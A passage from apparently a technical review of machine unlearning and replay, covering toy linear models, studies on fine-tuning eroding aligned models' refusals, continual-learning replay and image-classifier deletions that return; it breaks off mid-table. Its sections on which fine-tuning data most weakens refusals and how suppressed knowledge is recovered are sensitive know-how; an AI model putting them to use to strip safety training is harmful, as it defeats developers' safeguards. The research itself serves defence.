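A model with only two weights is simple enough to show the whole process. Its output for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The retained input is $r=(1,0)$, with a target of 1, and the forbidden input is $f=(0.8,0.6)$. The original weights are $(1,\tfrac13)$, which give 1 for both inputs. The goal of unlearning is to reduce the output for $f$ to 0. Training on an input moves the weights along that input, in proportion to the error.

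The simplest way to unlearn $f$ is to subtract it from the weights, which leaves about $(0.2,-0.27)$. The output for $f$ is then 0, but the output for $r$ has fallen to 0.2 because the two inputs overlap. Replaying $r$ alone moves the first weight back to 1. This restores the output for $r$ and also raises the output for $f$ to 0.64, although no training step used $f$.

With a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, the dot-product formula predicts that the first replay step will lower the loss on the old answer to $f$ by 0.064, close to the actual decrease of 0.062.

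Now suppose the unlearning holds $r$ at 1. Only the second weight can change, and it has to fall to $-\tfrac43$ for $f$ to give 0. Replaying $r$ then changes nothing, because the model already gets it right and the gradient is zero. In the first case, replay brought $f$ back only because the unlearning had damaged $r$ and replay repaired it.

Replaying $r$ doesn't protect the suppression either. Suppose the model next learns a new task, $n=(0,1)$ with a target of $\tfrac13$. This moves the second weight back to $\tfrac13$ and restores $f$ to 1. Mixing $r$ into the training doesn't affect the second weight, because $r$ depends only on the first. The original model already gave the right output for $n$, but unlearning spoiled it, and the unlearning objective did not prevent this because $n$ was not in the retain set.

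An operator could also replay the suppression by adding "$f$ should be 0" to the training on $r$ and $n$. Two weights cannot meet all three targets, because $f=0.8r+0.6n$, which equals 1 when $r$ and $n$ are correct. If the three squared errors count equally, minimizing their sum leaves $f$ at 0.5 and makes both useful outputs less accurate.

| Stage | Weights | Output for $r$ | Output for $n$ | Output for $f$ |
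|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (1, 0.33) | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Subtract $f$ | (0.2, −0.27) | 0.2 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Then replay $r$ | (1, −0.27) | 1 | −0.27 | 0.64 |
| Unlearn $f$ while holding $r$ | (1, −1.33) | 1 | −1.33 | 0 |
| Then replay $r$ | (1, −1.33) | 1 | −1.33 | 0 |
| Then learn $n$, with or without $r$ | (1, 0.33) | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Fit $r$, $n$ and "$f$ should be 0" together | (0.6, 0.03) | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

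Adding a third weight that only $f$ uses removes the conflict. If $f$ becomes $(0.8,0.6,1)$ and the other inputs have zero as their third entry, the weights $(1,\tfrac13,-1)$ meet all three targets. Training on $r$ and $n$ does not change the third weight, so the suppression lasts without replay.

Weight decay would change that by shrinking the third weight towards zero during a long later training run. Training on $r$ and $n$ would maintain the other two weights, so $f$ would slowly return. This would be a counterpart of spontaneous recovery. Occasionally replaying the suppression would help here by restoring the third weight.

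The example is much simpler than a language model. In a language model, the gradients change as the weights change, so two examples that overlap at the start of training may not overlap later. A large model probably has many weights that could do what the third weight does here, but training may not use them. A refusal is also a pattern of behaviour across many words, which a single output cannot represent.

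The example is also weak evidence about hidden memory, because in the two-weight model the answer to $f$ follows from $r$ and $n$. A retrained reference model that had learned only those two would also give 1 for $f$. Nobody could work out the names of the invented authors in this way, however.

### Disuse is not deletion

Some unlearning methods continue training on the retain set and leave out the forget set, on the idea that unused knowledge will fade, as people often expect of an unused skill. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) analysed why this tends to fail.

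They studied linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, as in the two-weight example. Their model has more weights than training examples and fits every example exactly. Fine-tuning then finds the weights closest to the original ones, $w_o$, that fit the retained examples:

$$w_t=\arg\min_w \lVert w-w_o\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad X_t^\top w=y_t$$

Here $X_t$ holds the retained inputs used for fine-tuning and $y_t$ their targets. The original weights already fit these examples, so the solution closest to those weights is the original model. Its loss on the forget set remains zero, whereas the retrained reference model generally makes errors there. Ding and colleagues prove this both when the retain and forget sets have separate features and when some features overlap. In the two-weight example, training the original model on $r$ would also leave $f$ at 1.

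They found a similar result in an image classifier that was supposed to forget one of its ten classes. On a measure of forgetting where the retrained model scored 100, the classifier scored only 8 after continued training on the other classes.

The theorem assumes noiseless data and an exact fit. A language model never predicts its retained text perfectly, so further training on that text will always move the weights somewhat and may erode other knowledge. When networks lose unpractised skills through catastrophic forgetting, the cause is new learning rather than disuse. The theorem's result also applies to suppression, so replaying retained data that an unlearned model already handles well should neither strengthen the suppression nor undo it.

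### Do aligned models drift back towards pretraining?

Gradient overlap can explain why one example affects another, but not why harmless fine-tuning so often weakens a model's refusals. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general reason, which it calls elasticity. It argues that aligned models (those trained to behave as their developers intend, including through refusal training) tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

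Ji and colleagues start their argument from data compression. A program can give probable text a short code and improbable text a long one, so a model with a lower loss on a text can compress it better. They treat the model as a compressor of limited size that handles a huge pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a still smaller amount of later data. As the later data grow, compression of the alignment data changes faster than compression of the pretraining data, roughly in proportion to how much larger the pretraining dataset is. If it were a thousand times larger, compression of the alignment data would change about a thousand times as fast, up to a constant factor. The researchers compare the two datasets to connected springs, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

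The theorem assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the theory's main limitation. A more serious problem is that the theorem's model compresses all the datasets together, whereas ordinary fine-tuning leaves out the pretraining data, so no term in the loss pulls the model back towards them. The direction of the effect is also unclear. Under the paper's formula, a rise in the tracked quantity means better compression, but the text describes it as worse.

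The experiments are more convincing. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three models on three datasets, saving each model at three points. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and vice versa. Training a later version on an earlier one's outputs produced a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, a later version has already passed through the earlier state, and might return to it more easily for that reason rather than because of a pull towards pretraining.

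In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster, and the decline then levelled off. Models trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones behaved the same way. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and those with more pretraining.

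These tests used data chosen to reverse the earlier training, so they provide little evidence about harmless fine-tuning. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. This means it is not specific to safety, and it may be a general feature of recently learned behaviour.

Bach and colleagues tested the idea on individual examples of harmless data. They suspected that the examples with the largest gradients do the most damage, because the aligned model's answers to them differ most from the training targets. From 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, they selected 3,000 with large gradients, 3,000 with moderate ones and 3,000 at random. They then fine-tuned two aligned models on each selection and measured the attack success rate.

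| Training examples | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Large gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Training on examples with large gradients also moved the models' output probabilities closer to those of the pretrained models and further from those of the aligned ones, as elasticity predicts. The evidence from the weights is weaker. In the last layer, larger gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights, with correlations of 0.41 in a Qwen model and 0.18 in Llama, but the middle layers didn't show this pattern.

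Larger gradients also move the weights further, but this seems to explain only part of the damage. When Bach and colleagues limited the size of each update while training Qwen on four tasks in a row, the average attack success rate fell only from 36.7% to 31.2%, compared with 10.2% when they selected examples with moderate gradients. The content of the examples also seems to matter. Those with large gradients were mostly classification tasks and short factual questions, with answers averaging about 12 tokens (words or word fragments). Learning to answer briefly and directly might weaken refusals without any general pull towards pretraining.

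Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that does not depend on the size of the pretraining data. They apply the gradient-overlap calculation to the probability $s$ that a model gives an aligned response. In the simplest case, where aligned and non-aligned responses begin with different words, a training step changes $s$ in proportion to

$$s(1-s)\Big[-s\sum_i a_i^2+(1-s)\sum_i b_i^2+\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,p_i\Big]$$

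Here $a_i$ is the probability of word $i$ among aligned responses, $b_i$ its probability among non-aligned ones, and $p_i$ its probability in the training data. The last sum is the effect of the new data. The other two sums depend only on the model's current behaviour and oppose whichever kind of response dominates. A strongly misaligned model should therefore rebound as well, which fits the reversed experiment with film reviews.

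The formula also predicts that uniform refusals are easier to undo. The sum $\sum_i a_i^2$ is 1 if every refusal begins with the same word, but only 0.1 if refusals are spread evenly over ten opening words. Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the safety data and saw changes consistent with this prediction, which suggests that an operator who replays refusals should vary their wording.

They also predicted that a model that has lost its aligned behaviour should relearn it faster than it first learned it, which they call the rehearsal priming effect. Their experiments on safety and positive or negative sentiment confirmed this. This is the equivalent of savings for a suppressed behaviour, and it suggests that a short refresher could restore refusals that later training has weakened. The theory assumes that the overlaps between examples stay roughly stable during fine-tuning. Earlier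 work supports this assumption for short runs, but an operator who updates a model for months could not rely on it.

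## Experiments on replay and the skills a model should keep

### Rehearsal in small networks

Most of the evidence for replay comes from experiments on skills that developers want to keep. The earliest of these experiments are decades older than today's language models. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that contain a one, such as 1+7 and 4+1, until it answered them all correctly, then taught it the sums that contain a two. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, the network's score on the first set fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first list much more gradually.

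Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the experiment and checked whether the network had really lost the ones. After 40 passes through the twos, it got 12.5% of the ones right. They then trained it on the ones and the threes together, and its score on the ones rose to 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five. Over those five passes it did about as well on the threes, which it had never seen, so the quick rise on the ones was not by itself evidence of savings. The network did clearly better on the ones only when the comparison covered the first 25 passes. Since an untrained network found the two sets equally hard, some of the old learning must have survived. French notes that later studies also found deeper forgetting, which quick retraining did not reverse.

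Hetherington and Seidenberg also tried what they called reminder or refresher trials. They phased in the twos, threes and fours while the network continued to practise the ones, as a teacher might. The network still got 91% of the ones right 35 passes and 2,730 trials on other sums after it last practised them. Without refreshers, its score on the ones had fallen to about 3 out of 16 after five passes through the twos. The refreshed network had practised the ones about 60 times instead of 40, but that difference seems too small to explain the result.

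Researchers called mixing old examples into new training rehearsal, a word borrowed from psychology. In 1995 Robins extended the method to cases where the old examples are no longer available, and called this pseudorehearsal. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs and mixed these artificial pairs into the new training. This greatly reduced forgetting, though less than rehearsing the original examples did. The artificial pairs record what the network does at the time they are collected, including any errors.

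### Replaying a model's own text

Robins needed random inputs because his networks could not generate their own. A language model learns to predict its training text, so it can generate similar text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated text can replace stored data. They added a replay term to the loss for the new task and compared two versions of that term.

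The first version is the ordinary training loss on the replayed text, also called the next-token loss. The second penalises any change in the model's output probabilities. It needs a frozen copy of the model, saved before the new training, and at each position in the text it computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\sum_v p_{\text{old}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, $p_{\text{old}}$ gives the frozen copy's probabilities and $p_\theta$ gives those of the model in training. The penalty is zero when the model gives the same probabilities as the frozen copy. This is distillation from the model's earlier version.

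Suppose that after some phrase the frozen copy gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, and that the replayed text continues with "cat". The next-token loss pushes the probability of "cat" up, while the KL penalty holds it at 60%. If the frozen copy wrote the replayed text, "dog" will appear in 40% of such cases, so on average the two losses push the model in the same direction, though the next-token loss is noisier. But if the text comes from somewhere else, "dog" might appear 90% of the time. The next-token loss would then move the model's probability of "dog" toward 90%, while the KL penalty would still hold it at 40%.

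Marek and colleagues first trained a tiny model with two million weights on four tasks in a row: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model lost each task as it learned the next ones. In the replay version, the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. This eliminated the forgetting. By the fourth task, the examples of addition came from a model that had itself depended on generated examples to remember addition, but errors did not build up from one copy to the next in this simple setting.

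In the next experiment, which used ordinary text, the researchers trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Fine-tuning alone taught the mathematics well but made the model worse at predicting the web pages. Replay with the KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the replayed text was real or generated by the model, and replay with the next-token loss was only slightly worse. Training a small adapter instead of all the weights taught the model less mathematics and caused more forgetting than replay.

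The largest model they tested was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has about a billion weights and is trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's original training data is not public, so they tried two replacements: the pretraining data of a different model, OLMo 3, and text that Llama generated when given only the marker that opens a document. Llama produced the kind of text it had seen in pretraining, such as the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

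Both replacements almost completely prevented forgetting when used with the KL penalty. With the next-token loss, however, the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest this happened because the model had to learn another new body of text in addition to Verilog.

Substitute data does not always have this effect. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested it with adapters on models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Replaying substitute data alone reduced forgetting about threefold, and adding a weak KL penalty reduced it more than sevenfold, with no loss of performance on the new task. A penalty ten times stronger prevented nearly all forgetting but slightly impaired learning of the new task. The two studies found different effects from the next-token loss on substitute data, perhaps because some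 substitutes resemble the original data more closely than others. In both studies, a penalty on changed probabilities made replay more reliable.

### Replaying a model's own answers

Text generated without a prompt mostly preserves general knowledge. To preserve skill at particular tasks, an operator can instead collect the model's answers to questions from those tasks. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three models on eight tasks in a row, including classifying political stances, summarising meetings and completing Python code. After each task, the latest version of the model answered questions from all the earlier tasks. The researchers kept the best answers and mixed them into training on the next task.

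Each task had 5,000 training examples, and in the main experiment they added only 50 replayed examples per task, or 1%. By the eighth task, those 50 were split among the seven earlier tasks, about seven each. The table shows how many points the models lost on average between finishing a task and finishing the whole series.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 13.9 | 10.9 | 17.1 |
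| Replay of stored correct answers | 4.3 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Replay of the model's answers, chosen by task score | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Replay of the model's answers, chosen by confidence | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Distillation | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Distillation led to the least forgetting, but the models also learned less. With Qwen 2.5, distillation gave a final average accuracy of 61.2%, compared with 65.5% for replay of answers chosen by task score. Most of the gap came from summarising meetings, where the distilled model scored 27.8 and the replay model scored 63.8.

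Chen and colleagues found that replaying the model's own answers worked better than replaying stored correct ones, but only when they selected good answers. When they kept the lowest-scoring answers instead, forgetting was worse than with the stored ones. They take this as evidence that the answers help because they come from the model. But the bad answers also came from the model, so their origin alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit. Their mathematical argument is more useful. It shows that, on average, a training step on the replayed answers moves the model back towards the version that produced them, but only towards the part of that version's behaviour that passed the selection.

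### Limits on what a model can hold

Replay cannot preserve everything if the model has no room for the new material. Current language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so one with six million weights can hold at most about three megabytes. Marek and colleagues trained one model of this size on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on generated text. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had little spare capacity, and its English got worse with every improvement in Spanish.

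Experiments with models of different sizes and amounts of pretraining confirmed this. When the penalty was weak, every model reached a target level of Spanish but forgot a lot of English. When it was strong, the small and heavily trained models failed to reach the target even after 100 passes through the data. The two-weight example in the previous section had the same problem, because two weights could not satisfy three conflicting targets. Suppression also uses capacity, so in a model with little to spare, replaying the suppression may come at the expense of the new task or an old skill.

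Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, although replay made a bigger difference than size. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* found instead that larger models forgot more when there was no replay. Its models may have differed in more than size, so the two results do not necessarily conflict, but they suggest that size alone does not protect a model from forgetting.

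Marek and colleagues found that fine-tuning at a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but halving an already low rate doubled the number of steps needed. With replay, they could use a high rate and still avoid most of the forgetting. This saves time, but it could be risky for an unlearned model because larger steps may disturb the suppression more. Replay that protects only the wanted skills would not reveal the damage.

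Most of these experiments trained models with at most 46 million weights on a single new task. Chen and colleagues provided better evidence about larger models and longer series of tasks, but did not test how much the models could hold.

### Replay can also help the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can speed up new learning, even though some of the training goes to old material. They trained models with 150 million weights on up to four billion tokens of general web text and four million tokens from a target domain, either mathematics, code or instruction following. They varied how much web text they mixed in while the model learned the target domain, and kept the total number of training steps the same.

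The experiments measured the benefit of replay as data efficiency. A data efficiency of 1.87 means that training without replay would need 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss on new examples from the target domain. Training with replay on four million target tokens would then match training without replay on about 7.5 million.

| Target domain | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Replay and earlier target data |
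|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The first column compares fine-tuning with and without replay. The other two concern mid-training, in which developers introduce the target data towards the end of pretraining instead of starting a separate run. Their baseline is mid-training without replay, which was already much better than ordinary fine-tuning. For the last column, Kotha and Liang could also move some of the target data to the start of pretraining. Replay mattered less when they did this, and it no longer helped when three quarters of the target data was in the first stage.

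The benefit also appeared in models with eight billion weights. Mixing general instructions and answers into training on web navigation raised accuracy by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of 32.9%. These general examples helped more than examples from another web navigation task. In a separate test, replaying general web text while teaching a model Basque raised its accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%.

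Kotha and Liang suggest that replay may help by making fine-tuning slightly more stable in its first few steps, when it is unstable. It may also prevent the model from fitting the quirks of a small dataset too closely. Neither explanation requires the model to have forgotten anything useful, so the improvement may not come from better memory.

Kotha and Liang replayed web pages that were new to the model, drawn from the same source as the old ones, which makes their method less like human rehearsal than the name suggests. Fresh pages also make replay more likely to include documents the forget set missed. This could happen often, because operators now have a reason to replay general data even if they don't care about forgetting.

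### Replay in a released model

Developers already use these methods on large models. The British company Locai Labs made Jupiter-N, an openly released model with 120 billion weights, by fine-tuning Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. According to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026), the aim was to teach the model Welsh, British social norms and how to use a computer's command line while preserving its existing skills. About 22% of the training examples were replay. Some came from Nemotron's original training data, and the unmodified Nemotron generated the rest by answering general questions and writing out its reasoning. Replay made up only about 10% of the tokens in the datasets, because the command-line examples were very long.

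Jupiter-N gained 9.1 points on a test of command-line tasks and 5.25 points on a test of general knowledge in Welsh. It scored 94.0% on school mathematics, compared with 93.6% for Nemotron. It completed 53.8% of harmful tasks with reasoning switched on, down from 55.4%, and 73.4% with reasoning off, down from 78.6%. It is unclear whether replay caused these changes, because Drayson does not report results for a 120-billion-parameter version trained without it.

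Drayson compared fine-tuning with and without generated replay on a smaller model with four billion weights. With reasoning on, the model's score for following instructions fell from 88.7% to 86.1% without replay and to 88.2% with it. Its mathematics score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. This pattern would make sense because the replay examples came from chats and instructions, but it did not hold in another set of runs with reasoning off. There, a model with replay did worse than the original at following instructions and slightly better at mathematics. Drayson also changed other training settings between runs. Jupiter-N shows that replay is practical at this scale, but it gives little evidence of how much replay contributes.

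### Samples from before or after unlearning

The better-controlled experiments show that replay preserves the behaviour it samples. Developers usually want this, because the earlier model has the skills they are trying to keep. After unlearning, however, it matters whether the samples come from the model before or after the unlearning.

Samples from before the unlearning could contain the forgotten facts. Removing every sample that mentions those facts might not be enough, because a KL penalty would still pull the model towards its old probabilities on related text, and where the gradients overlap, this could also bring back the forgotten answers. An operator could use samples from before the unlearning without noticing the mistake. For example, Locai Labs has published Jupiter-N's training data, including the replay examples. If a developer made Jupiter-N unlearn something and later used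 those examples to protect its skills, they would all date from before the unlearning.

Samples from after the unlearning are safer, but they preserve the suppression only if they cover topics close to the forgotten subject. A random collection of essays and Python code will rarely mention ten invented authors, so replaying it would do little to keep their names from returning. Some samples might even contain the forgotten facts. After its instruction training, Llama still produced pretraining-like text when prompted with only the opening marker. Similarly, a model that has unlearned facts in question-and-answer form might still include them when it writes an article.

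The operator could avoid the first problem by asking the unlearned model about the forgotten subject and replaying its answers, much as Chen and colleagues did with earlier tasks. If the operator kept only factually correct answers, however, they would discard every "I don't know" and keep any forgotten fact the model still reveals. Selecting by the model's confidence would probably keep the "I don't know" answers, provided the model gives them consistently.

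None of the studies in this section used an unlearned model, and no published study seems to compare replay samples from before and after unlearning. A direct test would train copies of one unlearned model on the same new task, one with samples from before the unlearning, one with samples from after it, and one with no replay. It should also give a retrained reference model the same training, because samples from before the unlearning could teach the forgotten facts to a model that had never known them.

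## Experiments on image models

Researchers can run part of this test on small image classifiers because retraining one to serve as the reference model takes only hours. A classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as airplane or frog. After unlearning, it may still recognise a deleted picture of an airplane simply because it learned what airplanes look like from other pictures. The reference model shows how much of this ordinary generalisation to expect. Language models are harder to judge because they can work out many facts from related ones and their scores depend on how the questions are worded.

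### Deleted pictures that come back

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used this advantage in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They trained networks with about 11 million weights on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 tiny training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. In the main experiment, they tried to remove 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures in CIFAR-10. In others, they removed 500 pictures from across all ten classes, or a tenth of the apple pictures in CIFAR-100.

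When the forget set held typical or randomly selected airplanes, the reference model correctly classified nearly all of them without having been trained on them, so there was almost nothing to unlearn. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore concentrated on the 500 most atypical airplanes, those that fit the pattern of their class worst. The reference model correctly classified slightly fewer than half of these.

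They compared nine existing unlearning methods:

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | Alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set |
| SCRUB | Pushes the outputs on the forget set away from the original model's and keeps those on the retain set close |
| Random relabelling | Trains on the forget set with new random labels at every step |
| Circuit breakers | Pushes internal activations on the forget set away from the original model's |
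| Fine-tuning with weight decay | Trains on the retain set while shrinking all weights |
| L1-sparse | Does the same with a penalty that favours weights of exactly zero |
| Selective synaptic dampening | Shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, then trains on the retain set |
| Weight attenuation | Halves every weight, then trains on the retain set |
| Weight dropout | Sets a random 20% of weights to zero, then trains on the retain set |

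The researchers then trained each unlearned network for ten more passes through only the retained pictures. This is replay of retained data without a new task. After SCRUB, circuit breakers or random relabelling, accuracy on the deleted airplanes rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The reference model stayed just below 50% after the same training. The networks cannot have learned to recognise the deleted pictures from the retained ones, so they must have kept something from their original training.

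Although practising "orange" made "banana" harder for people to recall, practising the remaining airplanes brought the deleted ones back in the network. The effect was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues used test pictures that the network had never trained on. Familiar material therefore seems better at reviving what the network learned alongside it. They did not compare networks that learned a new task with and without replay, so the experiment does not show whether replay would add to the recovery that the new task causes on its own.

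Two common checks failed to reveal the hidden memory. The first, a simple privacy attack that guesses whether a picture was in the training data, was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the reference model, compared with 50% for random guessing. The second was rounding the weights, which often restores unlearned knowledge in language models. In these classifiers, rounding hardly changed accuracy on the deleted pictures until the weights were down to about 8 bits, when the networks stopped working.

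### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable methods had left the weights too close to their original values. They measured the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights, and found that methods with a larger distance generally resisted recovery better. SCRUB, circuit breakers and random relabelling moved the weights only a little. L1-sparse and fine-tuning with weight decay moved them further and allowed less recovery. Fine-tuning on the retain set without a penalty on the weights failed to unlearn the pictures at all, as expected from the theorem about disuse.

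They also examined mixtures of the two sets of weights:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if accuracy stays high for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, that is, along the whole straight path between them. SCRUB's network was connected to the original in this way, but the reference model and the networks from the more resistant methods were not. Distance predicted resistance better than connectivity did.

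These findings suggested three remedies. Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. The noise damages all of the network's capabilities, and training on the retained pictures can restore only the ones those pictures cover. A second method trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. The third, connectivity-based fine-tuning, makes a network with weights halfway between those of the original and the unlearned network perform badly. This method was less effective than the other two on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it did not move the weights as far.

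The table compares weight distortion with fine-tuning with weight decay on the atypical pictures. Recovery means ten further passes through the retained pictures.

| Method and length of unlearning | Forget set, before recovery | Forget set, after recovery | Test set, after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 1 pass | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Weight decay, 10 passes | 94.5% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
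| Weight decay, 100 passes | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight distortion, 1 pass | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight distortion, 100 passes | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Weight distortion worked after a single pass. Running 100 passes of unlearning took about two and a half hours, and training the original network took only three, so an operator who needed that many passes might as well retrain from scratch. But weight distortion still allowed some recovery and made the network about three points less accurate on new pictures. The methods that resisted recovery best generally had the lowest test accuracy.

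The results were similar on a collection of larger photographs. After further training on the retained pictures, the reference model recognised 63.5% of the deleted ones, SCRUB's network 93.4%, the weight distortion network 78.9%, and the distance reward network 73.9%. But on a network with twice as many weights, the distance reward no longer prevented recovery. Siddiqui and colleagues had reused the settings from the smaller network, so better settings might have helped.

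The classifiers gained extra protection from adding the distance reward after SCRUB or circuit breakers, but not from a method designed for language models, which trains an unlearned model against simulated attempts to restore the knowledge.

A large change in the weights still does not prove that anything was removed. Swapping two neurons together with all their connections would move the weights a long way without changing any output. Noise makes more sense as a remedy because it destroys information. With enough repetitions, the shrinking and noise that Tran and Woo use would return a network to something like its untrained state.

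### When a later deletion undoes an earlier one

Later training can also be further unlearning, since an operator who receives several deletion requests has to unlearn repeatedly, and each round changes the weights again. Park, Shin and Woo (2026) tested this in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* by removing three classes from a CIFAR-100 classifier in each of three rounds. The methods could use the classes that remained in each round but not those already deleted. The table shows how many test pictures from the deleted classes the network still classified correctly.

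| Method | First three classes, just after deletion | The same classes, after the second round | First six classes, after the third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 16.3% | 68.8% | 65.4% |
| Boundary shrinking | 12.9% | 45.3% | 36.7% |
| SalUn | 1.3% | 16.1% | 16.8% |
| SCRUB | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| SAFER | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained reference model | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Boundary shrinking trains the network to give each deleted picture the most similar wrong label. SalUn uses random relabelling but updates only the weights most sensitive to the forget set. With gradient ascent, the return was even stronger in a classifier of 100 people's faces, where accuracy on the first three people rose from 36.3% to 92.4% after the next deletion.

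SCRUB did well in Park and colleagues' study, although the airplanes it removed in the other study came back almost completely. The difference is probably that Park and colleagues deleted whole classes. No retained picture carries a deleted class's label, so every training step on retained data makes that label less likely. In the other study, each deleted airplane shared its label with 4,500 retained ones. Even plain training on the remaining classes brought accuracy on the first three deleted classes to 0% and kept it there. It worked less completely on the classes deleted in the second and third rounds, which still scored 1.9% and 8.8% just after deletion, and accuracy on the retained classes fell from 76.7% to 68.5% in the second round. Ding and colleagues saw much less forgetting from a similar procedure, so this result seems to depend on the training settings.

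Park and colleagues propose SAFER, which trains the network to spread its probability for each deleted picture randomly over the retained classes and to give none to any deleted class. Each new round therefore suppresses the labels from earlier rounds again, without needing the old pictures. This is a mild form of replaying the suppression. SAFER also groups retained pictures of the same class more tightly, and both parts helped in separate tests.

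SAFER was less successful when Park and colleagues removed individual people from a model that estimates age. The deleted photographs kept valid labels, since a retained person could be the same age. After the second round, accuracy on the first group of 20 people rose from 71.9% to 76.0%, compared with 61.7% for the reference model. After the third round, SAFER's accuracy on all the people deleted in the first two rounds was 78.7%, compared with 66.8% for the reference model.

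Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, studied the same problem in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with descriptions. For each deletion, they trained a copy of the original model on the forget set, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Simply averaging the changes from several deletions can make them partly cancel out. When five kinds of animal were removed one after another in this way, accuracy on the first, the tailed frog, fell from 64% to 0%. It was still 0% after the third deletion, but rose to 4% after the fourth and 16% after the fifth.

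For each weight, CATA finds the direction that dominates across all the deletions so far and averages only the changes in that direction. If the first deletion lowers a weight by 0.3 and the other four leave it unchanged, a plain average lowers it by 0.06, while CATA lowers it by the full 0.3. This dilution under plain averaging may have contributed to the frog's return as much as conflict did. With CATA, accuracy on the frog stayed at 0% throughout, but accuracy on the retained classes ended at 54.3%, compared with 57.8% for plain averaging.

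CATA's protection was not always complete. After it removed the CIFAR-100 class "bed" from a larger version of CLIP, accuracy on that class rose from 0% to 26% after the next deletion and was still 25% after the fourth, before falling to 4%. Lin and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison, so some of this accuracy could be generalisation.

Whenever a new request arrives, CATA too repeats every earlier deletion, but it uses stored changes to the weights instead of the forget set. The operator also has to keep the original model, from which nothing has been deleted.

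A model's accuracy on a deleted class can rise even if it hasn't relearned to recognise that class. Another method that Lin and colleagues tested raised accuracy on the tailed frog from 0% back to 74%, but the model then recognised only 0.01% of pictures from the retained classes. A broken model that gives nearly the same answer for every picture will sometimes be right about a deleted class.

### Learning new tasks after a deletion

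An operator may both delete old material from a model and teach it new skills. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, tested this combination on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks. They trained a network on three tasks, deleted one class, and then trained it on the other two. They compared accuracy on the deleted class, averaged over three runs, before and after the last two tasks.

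| Method | Old pictures available | Just after deletion | After two more tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
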